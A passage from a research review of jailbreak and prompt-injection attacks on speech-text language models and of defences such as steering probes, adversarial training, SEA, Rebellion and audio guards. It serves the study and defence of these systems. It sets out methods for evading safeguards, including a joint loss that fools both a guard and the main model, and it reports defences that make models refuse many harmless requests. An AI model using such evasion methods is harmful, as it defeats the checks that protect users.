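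They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations a of one layer and estimates the probability that the model is following the attacker:

P = 1 / ( 1 + e^−(w·a + b) ).

The training examples were inputs with two competing instructions, completed either with the correct answer to the user's question or with the answer the attacker wanted. The weights w point from the first kind of behaviour to the second, so the defence moves the activations the other way:

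a′ = a − α · w / ‖w‖.

The audio experiments used Kimi-Audio and a synthetic voice reading the attacker's instruction, inserted at the start, middle or end of the recording. The probes were almost perfectly accurate in most layers, but the two kinds of answer came from different collections, so a probe could have learned to recognise their style. The steering experiments are more convincing. Moving activations in one direction made the model follow the user more often, and moving them in the other made it follow the attacker.

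Strong steering stopped the injected instructions completely, but accuracy on the user's own question remained lower than without an attack. Lu, Zeng and colleagues then trained second and third probes at right angles to the first, and at least two of the three exceeded 95% accuracy. Many directions can therefore separate the two behaviours, and ARGUS searches among them for one that does less harm to ordinary answers. It also adjusts the steering strength, steers only when a detector finds an injected instruction, and checks the reply afterwards.

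Ma and colleagues' computed segments, which made Qwen2-Audio transcribe speech when it had been told to translate, have a similar effect to a hidden spoken command. Lu, Zeng and colleagues argue that their defence should cope with unfamiliar attacks because it acts on this effect rather than on how the instruction got in. Their argument is reasonable, but their test set contained only one instruction, to print some random strings, always introduced in the same style. They also assume that the attacker doesn't have the model's weights. An attacker who had them could look for a sound that redirects the model without activating the detector that triggers the steering.

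### Adversarial training as a minimum of a maximum

Adversarial training changes the weights permanently, so it adds no work when the model answers. The usual objective for a refusal is

minimise over w: average over x of [ maximum over δ of −log P_w( refusal | x + δ ) ],

where w now stands for all the model's weights and x for a harmful spoken request. The inner maximum finds the perturbation that makes a refusal least likely. The outer minimum adjusts the weights so that the model refuses anyway. A separate loss on harmless requests keeps the model useful.

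In the worked example, a budget of 0.001 raises the log-odds of agreement from −3 to 1. Training could reduce the danger either by lowering the starting log-odds or by making the model less sensitive to each sample.

| Effect of training | Log-odds without attack | Log-odds under attack | Probability of agreement under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 1 | 73% |
| Lower starting point | −5 | −1 | 27% |
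| Half the sensitivity | −3 | −1 | 27% |
| Both | −5 | −3 | 5% |

Ordinary safety training makes the model less likely, before any attack, to comply with harmful requests. But it includes no perturbations, so it doesn't directly train the model to be less sensitive to them. Reducing compliance too far may also make the model refuse harmless requests.

The exact maximum cannot be computed for a real model, so developers approximate it with an attack. *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats* (Alexos, Peri and colleagues, Interspeech 2025) uses projected gradient descent without the projection to push the model towards opening its reply with a phrase of agreement. Training then makes the model likely to refuse the resulting recording. The paper's printed objective is wrong because it minimises the loss on the phrase of agreement over both the weights and the perturbation,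 which would train the model to comply. The accompanying algorithm trains on refusals, so the experiments probably did too.

### How much adversarial training achieved

Alexos and colleagues built two models by joining a Conformer encoder to Flan-T5 language models with 800 million and 3 billion parameters. They first trained both on 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks and 150 hours of harmless spoken questions. The adversarial stage lasted 100 epochs (passes through a set of training data) and alternated between harmless questions and 6,600 harmful ones in synthetic voices, about four hours of speech. The attack used 30 steps on the smaller model and 50 on the larger one. At 50 steps, one pass over the harmful recordings takes 330,000 gradient computations for the attack alone, about twice as many as a pass over all 160,000 harmless recordings takes.

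They then attacked each finished model, using its own gradients, on 66 harmful questions not used in training. Each attack ran for 50 steps with a step size of 0.001.

| Training | Harmless questions in the last stage | Attack success, smaller model | Attack success, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | – | 95.5% | 87.9% |
| Ordinary safety training | – | 92.4% | 51.5% |
| Adversarial training | 25,000 | 74.2% | 81.8% |
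| Adversarial training | 50,000 | 66.7% | 39.4% |
| Adversarial training | 160,000 | 80.3% | 28.8% |

*Calculated from the safety rates in Alexos and colleagues.*

The abstract reports relative improvements in safety of 45% to 300% for the best results. On the smaller model, the share of safe replies more than quadrupled, from 7.6% to 33.3%, but two out of three attacks still succeeded. The larger model improved more in practical terms, but successful attacks on it took only slightly more steps, an average of 19 compared with 17 after ordinary safety training.

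The amount of harmless data had a large but inconsistent effect. On the larger model, adversarial training with 25,000 harmless questions was far worse than ordinary safety training. On the smaller model, 50,000 questions worked better than 25,000 or 160,000. The researchers suggest that the smaller model overfits with too much harmless data. Choosing the best of three settings on the same 66 questions also makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new questions.

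Weaker attacks give a fuller picture of the larger model:

| Step size of the attack | No safety training | Ordinary safety training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 40.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.00005 | 58.5% | 18.8% | 6.1% |
| 0.0002 | 71.2% | 25.8% | 12.1% |
| 0.0005 | 83.3% | 39.4% | 22.7% |
| 0.001 | 87.9% | 51.5% | 28.8% |

*Attack success on the larger model after 50 steps, calculated from Alexos and colleagues.*

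Adversarial training helped at every attack strength, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Models with ordinary safety training gave almost no unsafe replies without an attack but many under a strong one, as the worked example would suggest.

The precise rates are less certain. With 66 questions, a success rate of 28.8% is compatible with a true rate of about 19% to 41%. A language model judged the replies, and in a sample of 100 labelled by four people, it caught only 65% of those the people considered unsafe. Alexos and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because the same judge scored every model. That would require the judge to miss the same share of unsafe replies for every model. It can't have done so, because if it had caught only 65% for the model without safety training, the observed 87.9% would imply a true rate above 100%.

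The attacks were probably louder than the paper suggests. It reports that the signal-to-noise ratio stayed above 50 dB even without a limit on the change to each sample. If samples run from −1 to 1, a single step of 0.001 lowers the ratio to about 34 dB for speech with an average amplitude of 0.05, so the reported figure presumably describes smaller steps.

The test on the larger model used the same attack as its training, with the same step size, number of steps and kind of target phrase. A different attack might do better, such as one with a target reply tailored to the model, since tailoring raised compliance on other models. Alexos and colleagues also do not report how often the model refuses harmless questions, so the effect on ordinary users is unknown. TransferBreaker, the similar defence for speech recognisers, reduced accuracy on clean speech.

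### Safety training with synthetic vectors

Spoken safety data is expensive to collect, but collections of harmful written requests with suitable refusals already exist. *SEA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient descent to turn such a text collection into training data for models that take audio, images or video. For audio, it produces vectors like those the audio encoder would output, without generating any sound.

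For each written request, a language model extracts the harmful phrase and replaces it in the text with a neutral one such as "this activity". The method then starts from the encoder's output for a silent recording and adjusts these vectors, E, to minimise

L(E) = −½ · [ log P( y₁ | q₁, E ) + log P( y₂ | q₂, E ) ].

Here q₁ asks what the recording contains, and y₁ names the harmful activity. The second pair is about the recording's style, to make the training data more varied. The computation is the same as in an attack, with the model's weights fixed, except that it changes the encoder's output directly and doesn't limit the size of the change. The resulting vectors go into the training data with the neutral text and the original refusal, so the model has to recognise the danger from the audio part of its input.

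On Qwen2-Audio, finding the vectors took 12 seconds per request on one consumer graphics card, or about ten hours for 3,000 requests. The search succeeded 98% of the time, and the model still named the right activity 97% of the time when the researchers reworded the question.

They compared ordinary fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies and keeps it close to its original behaviour.

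| Training of Qwen2-Audio | Whole request spoken | Only the harmful phrase spoken | Harmful phrase after white noise | Speech tasks, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 24.1% | 34.3% | 5.47 |
| Fine-tuning on text | 4.8% | 21.4% | 16.5% | 5.58 |
| Fine-tuning with SEA | 2.2% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 4.87 |
| DPO on text | 4.9% | 18.9% | 35.6% | 5.58 |
| DPO with SEA | 4.6% | 3.2% | 4.2% | 5.57 |

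*Unsafe replies, and quality scores on a benchmark of audio tasks, from Lu, Peng and colleagues.*

Text training alone did little to prevent unsafe replies when the harmful phrase was only in the audio. SEA almost eliminated them in those tests, and with DPO it did so without lowering the quality of ordinary answers. However, the tests suit SEA because they split each request between neutral text and a harmful phrase in the audio, as its training data does. When the whole request was spoken, SEA with DPO was hardly better than DPO on text.

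These tests added three seconds of ordinary white noise before the speech, so they don't measure resistance to computed perturbations. SEA's training objective also has no inner maximum. It teaches the model to refuse when the vectors have a harmful meaning, which corresponds to lowering the starting point in the worked example. An attacker could still look for a perturbation that moves the vectors to a region where the training had no effect.

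### Training on shifts inside the model

Some speech-text models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Rebellion*, Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-Audio to do this, using 1,000 harmful requests with reasoning that leads to a refusal and 2,000 harmless examples. The trained model refused every plain harmful request from AdvBench but still gave harmful replies to 26% of AdvWave attacks. Putting more weight on the safety data than on the harmless data made AdvWave more successful.

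The researchers noticed that the attack's added sound moved the model's internal representations slightly away from those for the plain request. Even a small shift changed the first word of many replies from a refusal to "Sure". Their method trains against the worst shift ϵ of limited size ρ:

minimise over w: maximum over ‖ϵ‖ ≤ ρ of [ α · L_safety(w, ϵ) + (1 − α) · L_harmless(w) ].

Only the safety loss contains the shift. The maximum would normally take many steps to find, so Huang and colleagues approximate it with one:

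ϵ = ρ · ∇L_safety / ‖∇L_safety‖.

Each training step therefore needs three gradient computations, one to find the shift and two to update the weights, which takes far less computation than running a 50-step attack on every harmful recording. The paper doesn't specify which quantity to differentiate by when finding the shift. It describes ϵ as a shift in representations, but writes the loss in the gradient as a function of the weights. This matters because shifting the weights would be a different method, related to techniques that train models to tolerate small changes in their weights.

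Huang and colleagues generated new AdvWave attacks for each model they tested, so the attacker had access to the defended weights.

| Length of the added sound | Ordinary reasoning training | Rebellion |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 seconds | 26.3% | 1.3% |
| About 6 seconds | 85.0% | 8.8% |
| About 9 seconds | 90.0% | 28.8% |
| About 12 seconds | 90.0% | 32.5% |

*Harmful replies from Huang and colleagues. The rates are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests 80 requests.*

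Rebellion also reduced harmful replies to reworded requests from 51% to zero. Accuracy on mathematics problems stayed at 36%, and accuracy on biology questions rose from 44% to 46%. Neither test contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so excessive refusals could have gone unnoticed.

Too large a shift weakens the defence. With ρ at its default of 10, 1.3% of attacks with the shortest sound produced harmful replies. With ρ at 100, 28.8% did, slightly worse than with ordinary training, and accuracy in biology fell to 39%. The researchers suspect that such a large shift makes the safety loss too difficult to reduce.

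With 12 seconds of added sound, 65% of replies from models trained with Rebellion began with "Sure", but only 32.5% were harmful. The attack targets a phrase that skips the reasoning stage and agrees immediately. The models often began that way, then reasoned about the request anyway and refused. This helps protect against an attack that targets only the opening phrase, but an attacker could target a longer reply, as Dingeto and colleagues did when they made models produce an entire harmful answer. Huang and colleagues didn't test such a target, so a better attack may produce harmful replies more than 32.5% of the time.

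### Guards that classify the input

A guard is a separate classifier that checks a request and can block it before the main model replies. The developer doesn't have to retrain the main model, and one guard can protect several models. Feng and colleagues describe three that accept audio:

- SALMONN-Guard is a speech-text model fine-tuned to recognise harmful combinations of sound and text. It also generates a prompt that encourages the main model to refuse.
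- OmniGuard is a small neural network that classifies embeddings, the vectors by which a larger model represents sound, images or text.
- VoiceShield is a classifier built on Whisper and meant for real-time use. In their tests it took 0.14 seconds per request, and when it blocked one, the system saved the time that the main model would have spent on a reply.

Feng and colleagues warn that guards remain vulnerable to sophisticated audio perturbations, but they didn't test this. They tested VoiceShield against reworded requests, changes of voice and ordinary audio edits, but not adaptive white-box attacks. It was much more effective against plainly spoken jailbreaks than against changes of voice.

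All three guards are neural networks, so an attacker with copies of the guard and the main model can compute gradients through both. Let G(x) be the guard's estimate of the probability that a recording is harmful. The attacker minimises

−log P( r | x + δ, p ) − λ · log( 1 − G(x + δ) ),

where r is the target reply, p the written prompt, and λ the weight on getting past the guard. The same projected gradient descent applies. An attack on the main model alone may fail against the guard simply because the attacker ignored it.

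Suppose the worked example also has a guard that starts with log-odds of 3 in favour of blocking the request, or a 95% chance. The guard is as sensitive to each sample as the main model, and at a random half of the samples, a change that helps to fool one also helps to fool the other. A perturbation aimed only at the main model then has no overall effect on the guard. A joint attack can use the half that helps with both, but at the other samples any gain against one model is an equal loss against the other.

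| Attack | Budget | Main model agrees | Guard lets the request through | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the main model only | 0.001 | 73% | 5% | 3% |
| On both | 0.001 | 27% | 27% | 7% |
| On both | 0.002 | 73% | 73% | 53% |
| On both | 0.003 | 95% | 95% | 91% |

*A constructed example; the last column assumes that the two outcomes are independent.*

The guard appears to stop nearly all attacks that ignore it, but if the attacker accounts for it, it mostly forces the perturbation to be louder, as noise flooding does. A real guard could be easier or harder to fool than this one, depending on how sensitive it is and how similar its gradients are to the main model's. Keeping the guard secret would make the attacker rely on transfer attacks, although a guard built on Whisper shares its design, and perhaps some of its weights, with a public model.

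An input guard also has to look for more than harmful words. Dingeto and colleagues hid their attack in a question about the weather, so a guard that judged only the intelligible words would find nothing harmful. Perturbations that silence a model or change its task need not involve a harmful request.

A filter that checks the finished reply would catch a harmful answer however the attacker obtained it. The perturbation can influence the filter only through the words of the reply, and because these are discrete tokens, the filter would be harder to attack with gradients. An attacker with access to the filter could still target it by adding its verdict to the judge's scores in an attack like Dingeto and colleagues'.

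## How reliable are the reported results, and how do these attacks compare with simpler ones?

Gradient attacks on speech-text models work, but their published success rates are hard to compare because research teams count different things. Where researchers tried a gradient attack and simpler methods on the same models, rewording the spoken request many times succeeded more often than computing a perturbation. A perturbation is mainly useful to an attacker who can't use the simpler methods, either because someone else is listening or because the attack has to work in another person's session.

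### What a success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability. That probability depends on the population of requests, the definition of success, and conditions such as the number of attempts. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each experiment measures its own accurately. In the paper's medical analogy, two-year survival under a new treatment can't be meaningfully compared with three-year survival under an old one, however many patients are enrolled.

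They discuss prompt attacks and leave out those that need the model's weights. Gradient attacks add conditions that can differ, including the budget, the number of steps and the carrier. Defence results also depend on the conditions. Noise stopped nearly all of *SpeechGuard*'s original attacks but only about a third of the adaptive ones, and *SPIRIT* tested its patching with clean recordings that a real defender wouldn't have.

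### One hundred replies, six success rates

Suppose that a team attacks 20 harmful spoken requests five times each, with a different random starting point each time, and collects 100 replies.

| Reply | Number |
|---|---|
| Refuses with a stock phrase, such as an apology | 20 |
| Declines in other words | 8 |
| Agrees, then stops or changes the subject | 14 |
| Garbled or empty | 10 |
| Unsafe, but about something the user didn't ask | 8 |
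| Harmful and relevant, but too vague to use | 12 |
| Harmful, relevant and specific | 25 |
| Harmful, relevant and specific, but includes a stock apology | 3 |

The 40 harmful and relevant replies come from 14 of the 20 requests. The model answers two of those 14 every time, even without an attack.

| Scoring rule | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No stock refusal phrase | 77% |
| Unsafe, on any subject | 48% |
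| Unsafe and relevant | 40% |
| Unsafe and relevant, leaving out the two requests that needed no attack | 33% |
| Unsafe, relevant and specific | 28% |
| Unsafe and relevant in at least one of the five attempts | 70% |

*A constructed example.*

When Fang and colleagues ran *SpeechGuard*'s attack on Qwen3-Omni, the model never refused, but according to their judge it actually complied in only 42% of cases.

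A search for refusal phrases counts garbled replies as successful attacks, while a search for phrases of agreement counts them as failed attacks. In *Now You Hear Me*, a study of spoken jailbreaks, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined failed attacks on Qwen2.5-Omni and found that only 13% were refusals. In the rest, the model stopped too early, repeated itself endlessly, or did both.

None of the six rates shows how much the computed perturbation contributed. If random noise of the same loudness, with the same number of attempts, produced unsafe and relevant replies 12% of the time, the perturbation would account for only 28 of the 40 percentage points. Comparing against such noise changed the conclusion for Peri and colleagues' transferred perturbations on SpeechGPT.

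### Why extra attempts distort comparisons

If request i succeeds with probability pᵢ on one attempt, the share of requests that succeed at least once in N independent attempts is, on average,

(1/J) · Σᵢ [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N ],

where J is the number of requests. Suppose that two models both give harmful replies 5% of the time on a single attempt. If every request has a 5% chance on the first model, 20 attempts break 64% of them. If the second model always answers 5% of requests and never answers the others, 20 attempts still break only 5%. The single-attempt rate therefore can't predict the rate for repeated attempts.

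Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect when they sampled repeated replies to 100 harmful requests. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, left the average success rate for a single attempt mostly unchanged except at the highest settings, but it made individual requests' success probabilities vary much more. Repeating a request helps little at low temperatures, where it tends to work either always or never, but helps more at higher temperatures, where more requests work some of the time.

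### Judges make different mistakes on different replies

If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless replies and misses a share m of harmful ones, the corrected success rate is

(observed rate − f) / (1 − f − m).

Chen, Kim and colleagues used this formula to correct their success rate for AdvWave-P, with f at 9.5% and m at 13.1%. The same correction would turn the 5.4% rate they found after removing the highest frequency band into −5%. A negative rate is impossible, so the judge must make fewer false alarms on those replies, and the researchers left such results uncorrected. They used different judges for different tests and did not pool the scores. They also warn that their main judge is a commercial model with no fixed version. Anyone who repeats the scoring later may get different labels.

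Judges can agree closely with people and still measure different things. Feng and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.86 for their judge, and Peng and colleagues report 0.97 for theirs. But Feng and colleagues' judge looks for specific, usable harmful content, while Peng and colleagues' judge scores replies from 1 to 5 and counts a 4 as a success, even though a reply scored 4 contains prohibited content that doesn't directly fulfil the request.

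### Budgets, decibels and "imperceptible"

The perturbation budgets in published attacks differ by a factor of 2,000. The table converts them to signal-to-perturbation ratios for speech with an average amplitude of 0.05. The conversion assumes that every sample changes by the full budget, so a real perturbation may be quieter.

| Budget | Attack | Lowest ratio allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Very long replies (Cheng and colleagues) | 54 dB |
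| 0.001 | Joint audio-text jailbreak (Krishnan and colleagues) | 34 dB |
| 0.01 | AdvWave-P (Chen, Kim and colleagues) | 14 dB |
| 0.05 | Jailbreak of public models (Djanibekov and colleagues) | 0 dB |
| 0.2 | Jailbreak within a question about the weather (Dingeto and colleagues) | −12 dB |

*Ratios calculated from the budgets.*

Many researchers call their perturbations imperceptible because the budget is small or the signal-to-noise ratio is high, without testing whether listeners can hear them. The claim is plausible for Peri and colleagues' perturbations, which have ratios of 62 to 68 dB, but much less so for perturbations with a budget of 0.01 or more. Chen, Kim and colleagues note that AdvWave-P limits only the peak of the perturbation and is not designed to hide it beneath louder sounds.

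Most of the listening tests measured whether people recognised a sentence they already knew, heard harmful instructions, or took an added sound for natural background noise, rather than whether they could hear the perturbation at all. Kang and colleagues asked the last of these questions about AdvWave. Listeners can only answer it if they can hear the sound, but Feng and colleagues' survey describes AdvWave's perturbations as imperceptible.

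The strongest evidence that listeners can't hear the perturbations comes from the feature attack on speech recognisers, where volunteers compared pairs of clean and attacked recordings and usually heard no difference. A stricter test would ask listeners to pick out the attacked recording from each pair. If they were right only about half the time, as they would be by guessing, the perturbation would be inaudible to them.

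### Simpler attacks on ten open models

In May 2026, Feng and colleagues compared five jailbreak methods on ten open speech-text models, using the same 100 harmful requests and the same judge. They ran no gradient attack, so their results show how well an attacker can do without one, but not how gradient-based perturbations compare with the five methods.

Three methods reword the request and read it aloud once. The other two keep the request's meaning and make 20 versions of the recording, and the attack counts as a success if any version works. One varies the speaker's language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speed, and the other applies ordinary audio edits. The researchers also tested two defences, the guard VoiceShield and a defensive prompt, which is a written instruction to refuse harmful spoken requests.

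| Attack | Attempts | No defence | Guard | Defensive prompt | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (harmful request read aloud) | 1 | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 3 |
| Explicit instructions to comply | 1 | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 11 |
| Narrative framing | 1 | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% | 12 |
| Request placed among harmless tasks | 1 | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% | 11 |
| Random audio edits | 20 | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% | 58 |
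| Random voices and accents | 20 | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% | 75 |
| Average of all rows above | | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% | |
| Harmless requests refused | | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% | |

*Attack success rates averaged over ten models, from Feng and colleagues. Times are without a defence and include preparing the audio and judging the reply.*

The "attack averages" in the table include the row with no attack. For the five attacks alone, the averages are 28.0% with no defence, 19.0% with the guard and 7.7% with the defensive prompt.

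Varying the voice had the highest success rate, but narrative framing came close with a single attempt and took about a sixth as long. Having 20 attempts can't fully explain the success of varied voices, because random edits also had 20 and succeeded half as often. Some of the difference may come from language, since most of the new versions were translations.

Both defences make the model much less useful to ordinary users. The guard almost eliminated jailbreaks with explicit instructions but did very little against changes of voice. The defensive prompt was more effective overall, but it made the model refuse nearly half of harmless requests.

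The averages don't show how much results differed between models. Narrative framing succeeded 86% of the time on the larger Voxtral model but only 5% on Audio Flamingo 3, which complied with 22% of the same requests when they were read aloud without it. The defensive prompt also affected models differently, raising refusals of harmless requests from 5% to 14% on MiDashengLM and from 6% to 53% on Audio Flamingo 3. On the larger Voxtral model, the prompt increased the success rate of one attack, placing the request among harmless tasks, from 39% to 50%.

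### AdvWave beside simpler methods

Peng and colleagues' benchmark includes a gradient attack, but not in its main results. They tested eight jailbreak methods on 12 models with 246 harmful requests, and AdvWave had the highest average success rate, 96.2%. They used the black-box version of AdvWave, which computes no perturbation and instead rewords the request, in their tests for up to 30 rounds, yet they present the result as a failure against direct manipulation of the audio.

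GPT-4o scored the replies with the same instructions during the rewording and in the final evaluation, so its mistakes may have inflated the reported success rate. People checked 180 replies from all the attacks and found only three false alarms, but that sample contained only about a dozen successful AdvWave replies.

An appendix gives results for AdvWave's gradient version on three models, without the part of the method that disguises the added sound. This allows a comparison with simpler methods on the same requests and with the same judge:

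| Method | Versions of each request | SpeechGPT | Qwen2-Audio | LLaMA-Omni | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request read aloud | 1 | 20.7% | 7.3% | 58.9% | 29.0% |
| Fixed story template | 1 | 13.8% | 28.9% | 35.4% | 26.0% |
| Basic audio edits | 18 | 69.5% | 34.1% | 97.6% | 67.1% |
| AdvWave, gradient version | 1, optimised | 72.4% | 82.9% | 88.2% | 81.2% |
| Random combinations of edits | up to 600 | 81.3% | 85.4% | 99.6% | 88.8% |
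| AdvWave, rewording only | up to 30 | 83.3% | 96.7% | 100.0% | 93.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 40 | 93.1% | 93.5% | 94.7% | 93.8% |

*Attack success rates from Peng and colleagues; averages for the simpler methods calculated from their results.*

The gradient attack was less successful than both rewording methods and the random combinations of edits on all three models, even though it had full access to them. But those simpler methods had many attempts. With one version of each request, the fixed story did worse on average than reading the request aloud. An attacker who can submit only one recording, but has a copy of the model to prepare it on, would do much better with the gradient attack.

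Peng and colleagues also measured how long the eight methods in their main comparison took. Methods with success rates above 60% typically took at least 100 seconds per request, while a rate of around 40% was possible in about ten seconds. They conclude that the slower attacks are impractical in the real world. That may be true in a live call, but 100 seconds is a small obstacle for someone working alone.

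Neither benchmark measured how long a gradient attack takes. Fitting a perturbation to one recording can take hundreds of forward and backward passes through the model. A universal perturbation, such as one of Raina and colleagues' silencing segments, can take hours to compute, but reusing it takes almost no computation.

Peng and colleagues also tested filters that read only the model's finished reply. The better one, LLaMA-Guard, cut the success of plain spoken requests from 21.5% to 0.4% and barely changed the models' accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions. But AdvWave's rewording still succeeded 81% of the time, and persuasive rewording 82%. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one harmful reply that the filter misses. For the three methods that rely on repeated attempts, the filter roughly doubled the number of attempts needed.

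### How much does the voice contribute?

Yu and colleagues report a 98.3% success rate on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older commercial model from Google. Most of the success comes from the wording, although they attribute their results to delivery in a synthetic voice that sounds authoritative, friendly or urgent.

| Input to Gemini 2.0 Flash | Success |
|---|---|
| Fictional story, as text | 86.2% |
| The same story, in the most successful of five vocal styles | 88.7% |
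| AdvWave's reworded requests, in an ordinary voice | 89.6% |
| AdvWave's reworded requests, in the best style from each round | 98.3% |

*AdvBench requests, from Yu and colleagues.*

Choosing a style in each round added almost nine percentage points to AdvWave's success rate. If the researchers tried all five styles in every round, as their description suggests, this version also had more attempts. When they read unmodified harmful requests in an urgent voice, the success rate rose from 4.3% to 5.6% against Gemini and from 1.0% to 1.6% against OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime. Over 300 requests, that is about four more successful replies from Gemini and two more from GPT-4o.

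The voice seems to matter more when GPT-4o is given a story. A neutral voice succeeded 48% of the time and the best style 58%. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the paper reports a neutral voice's success rate on the same requests as 56% in one place and 80% in another, so the best style, at 85%, added either 28 points or 4. A test with human speakers used only 20 requests, too few to settle the question.

### Who would need a perturbation?

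A user who wants a forbidden answer in their own session has little reason to compute a perturbation. They can reword the request as often as they like, and they don't need to hide it from other listeners. A white-box attack also requires a copy of the model, and someone with a copy can change its written instructions or retrain it to stop refusing.

Spoken attacks are harder to use when the attacker has to hide them from a listener. Feng and colleagues' narrative recordings lasted 25 seconds on average, compared with six for the plain requests, and anyone listening would hear the whole story. Spoken instructions also appear in a transcript, where a filter can look for them. A quiet perturbation could avoid both problems, though there is only limited evidence that listeners fail to notice these perturbations.

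An attacker who targets another person's session also loses the feedback that makes the simpler methods effective. In Peng and colleagues' tests, AdvWave's rewording took an average of 4.3 rounds and random edits took 58, and the attacker saw the reply after each round. Someone who plants a recording for a stranger to play may have only one chance and never see the result. They can prepare a universal perturbation in advance, but it has to work on the victim's model, with whatever instructions the user gives, and sometimes through a loudspeaker.

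Ordinary speech may be enough for an attack. Liu and colleagues' spoken commands in a foreign language usually worked without a perturbation. An attacker needs a perturbation only if the user would notice or understand the spoken command.

Spoken instructions can't achieve some attack goals. Whisper transcribes instructions in a recording rather than following them, so an attacker can't get an empty transcript by asking for one. Adding a computed sound before the speech can produce one.
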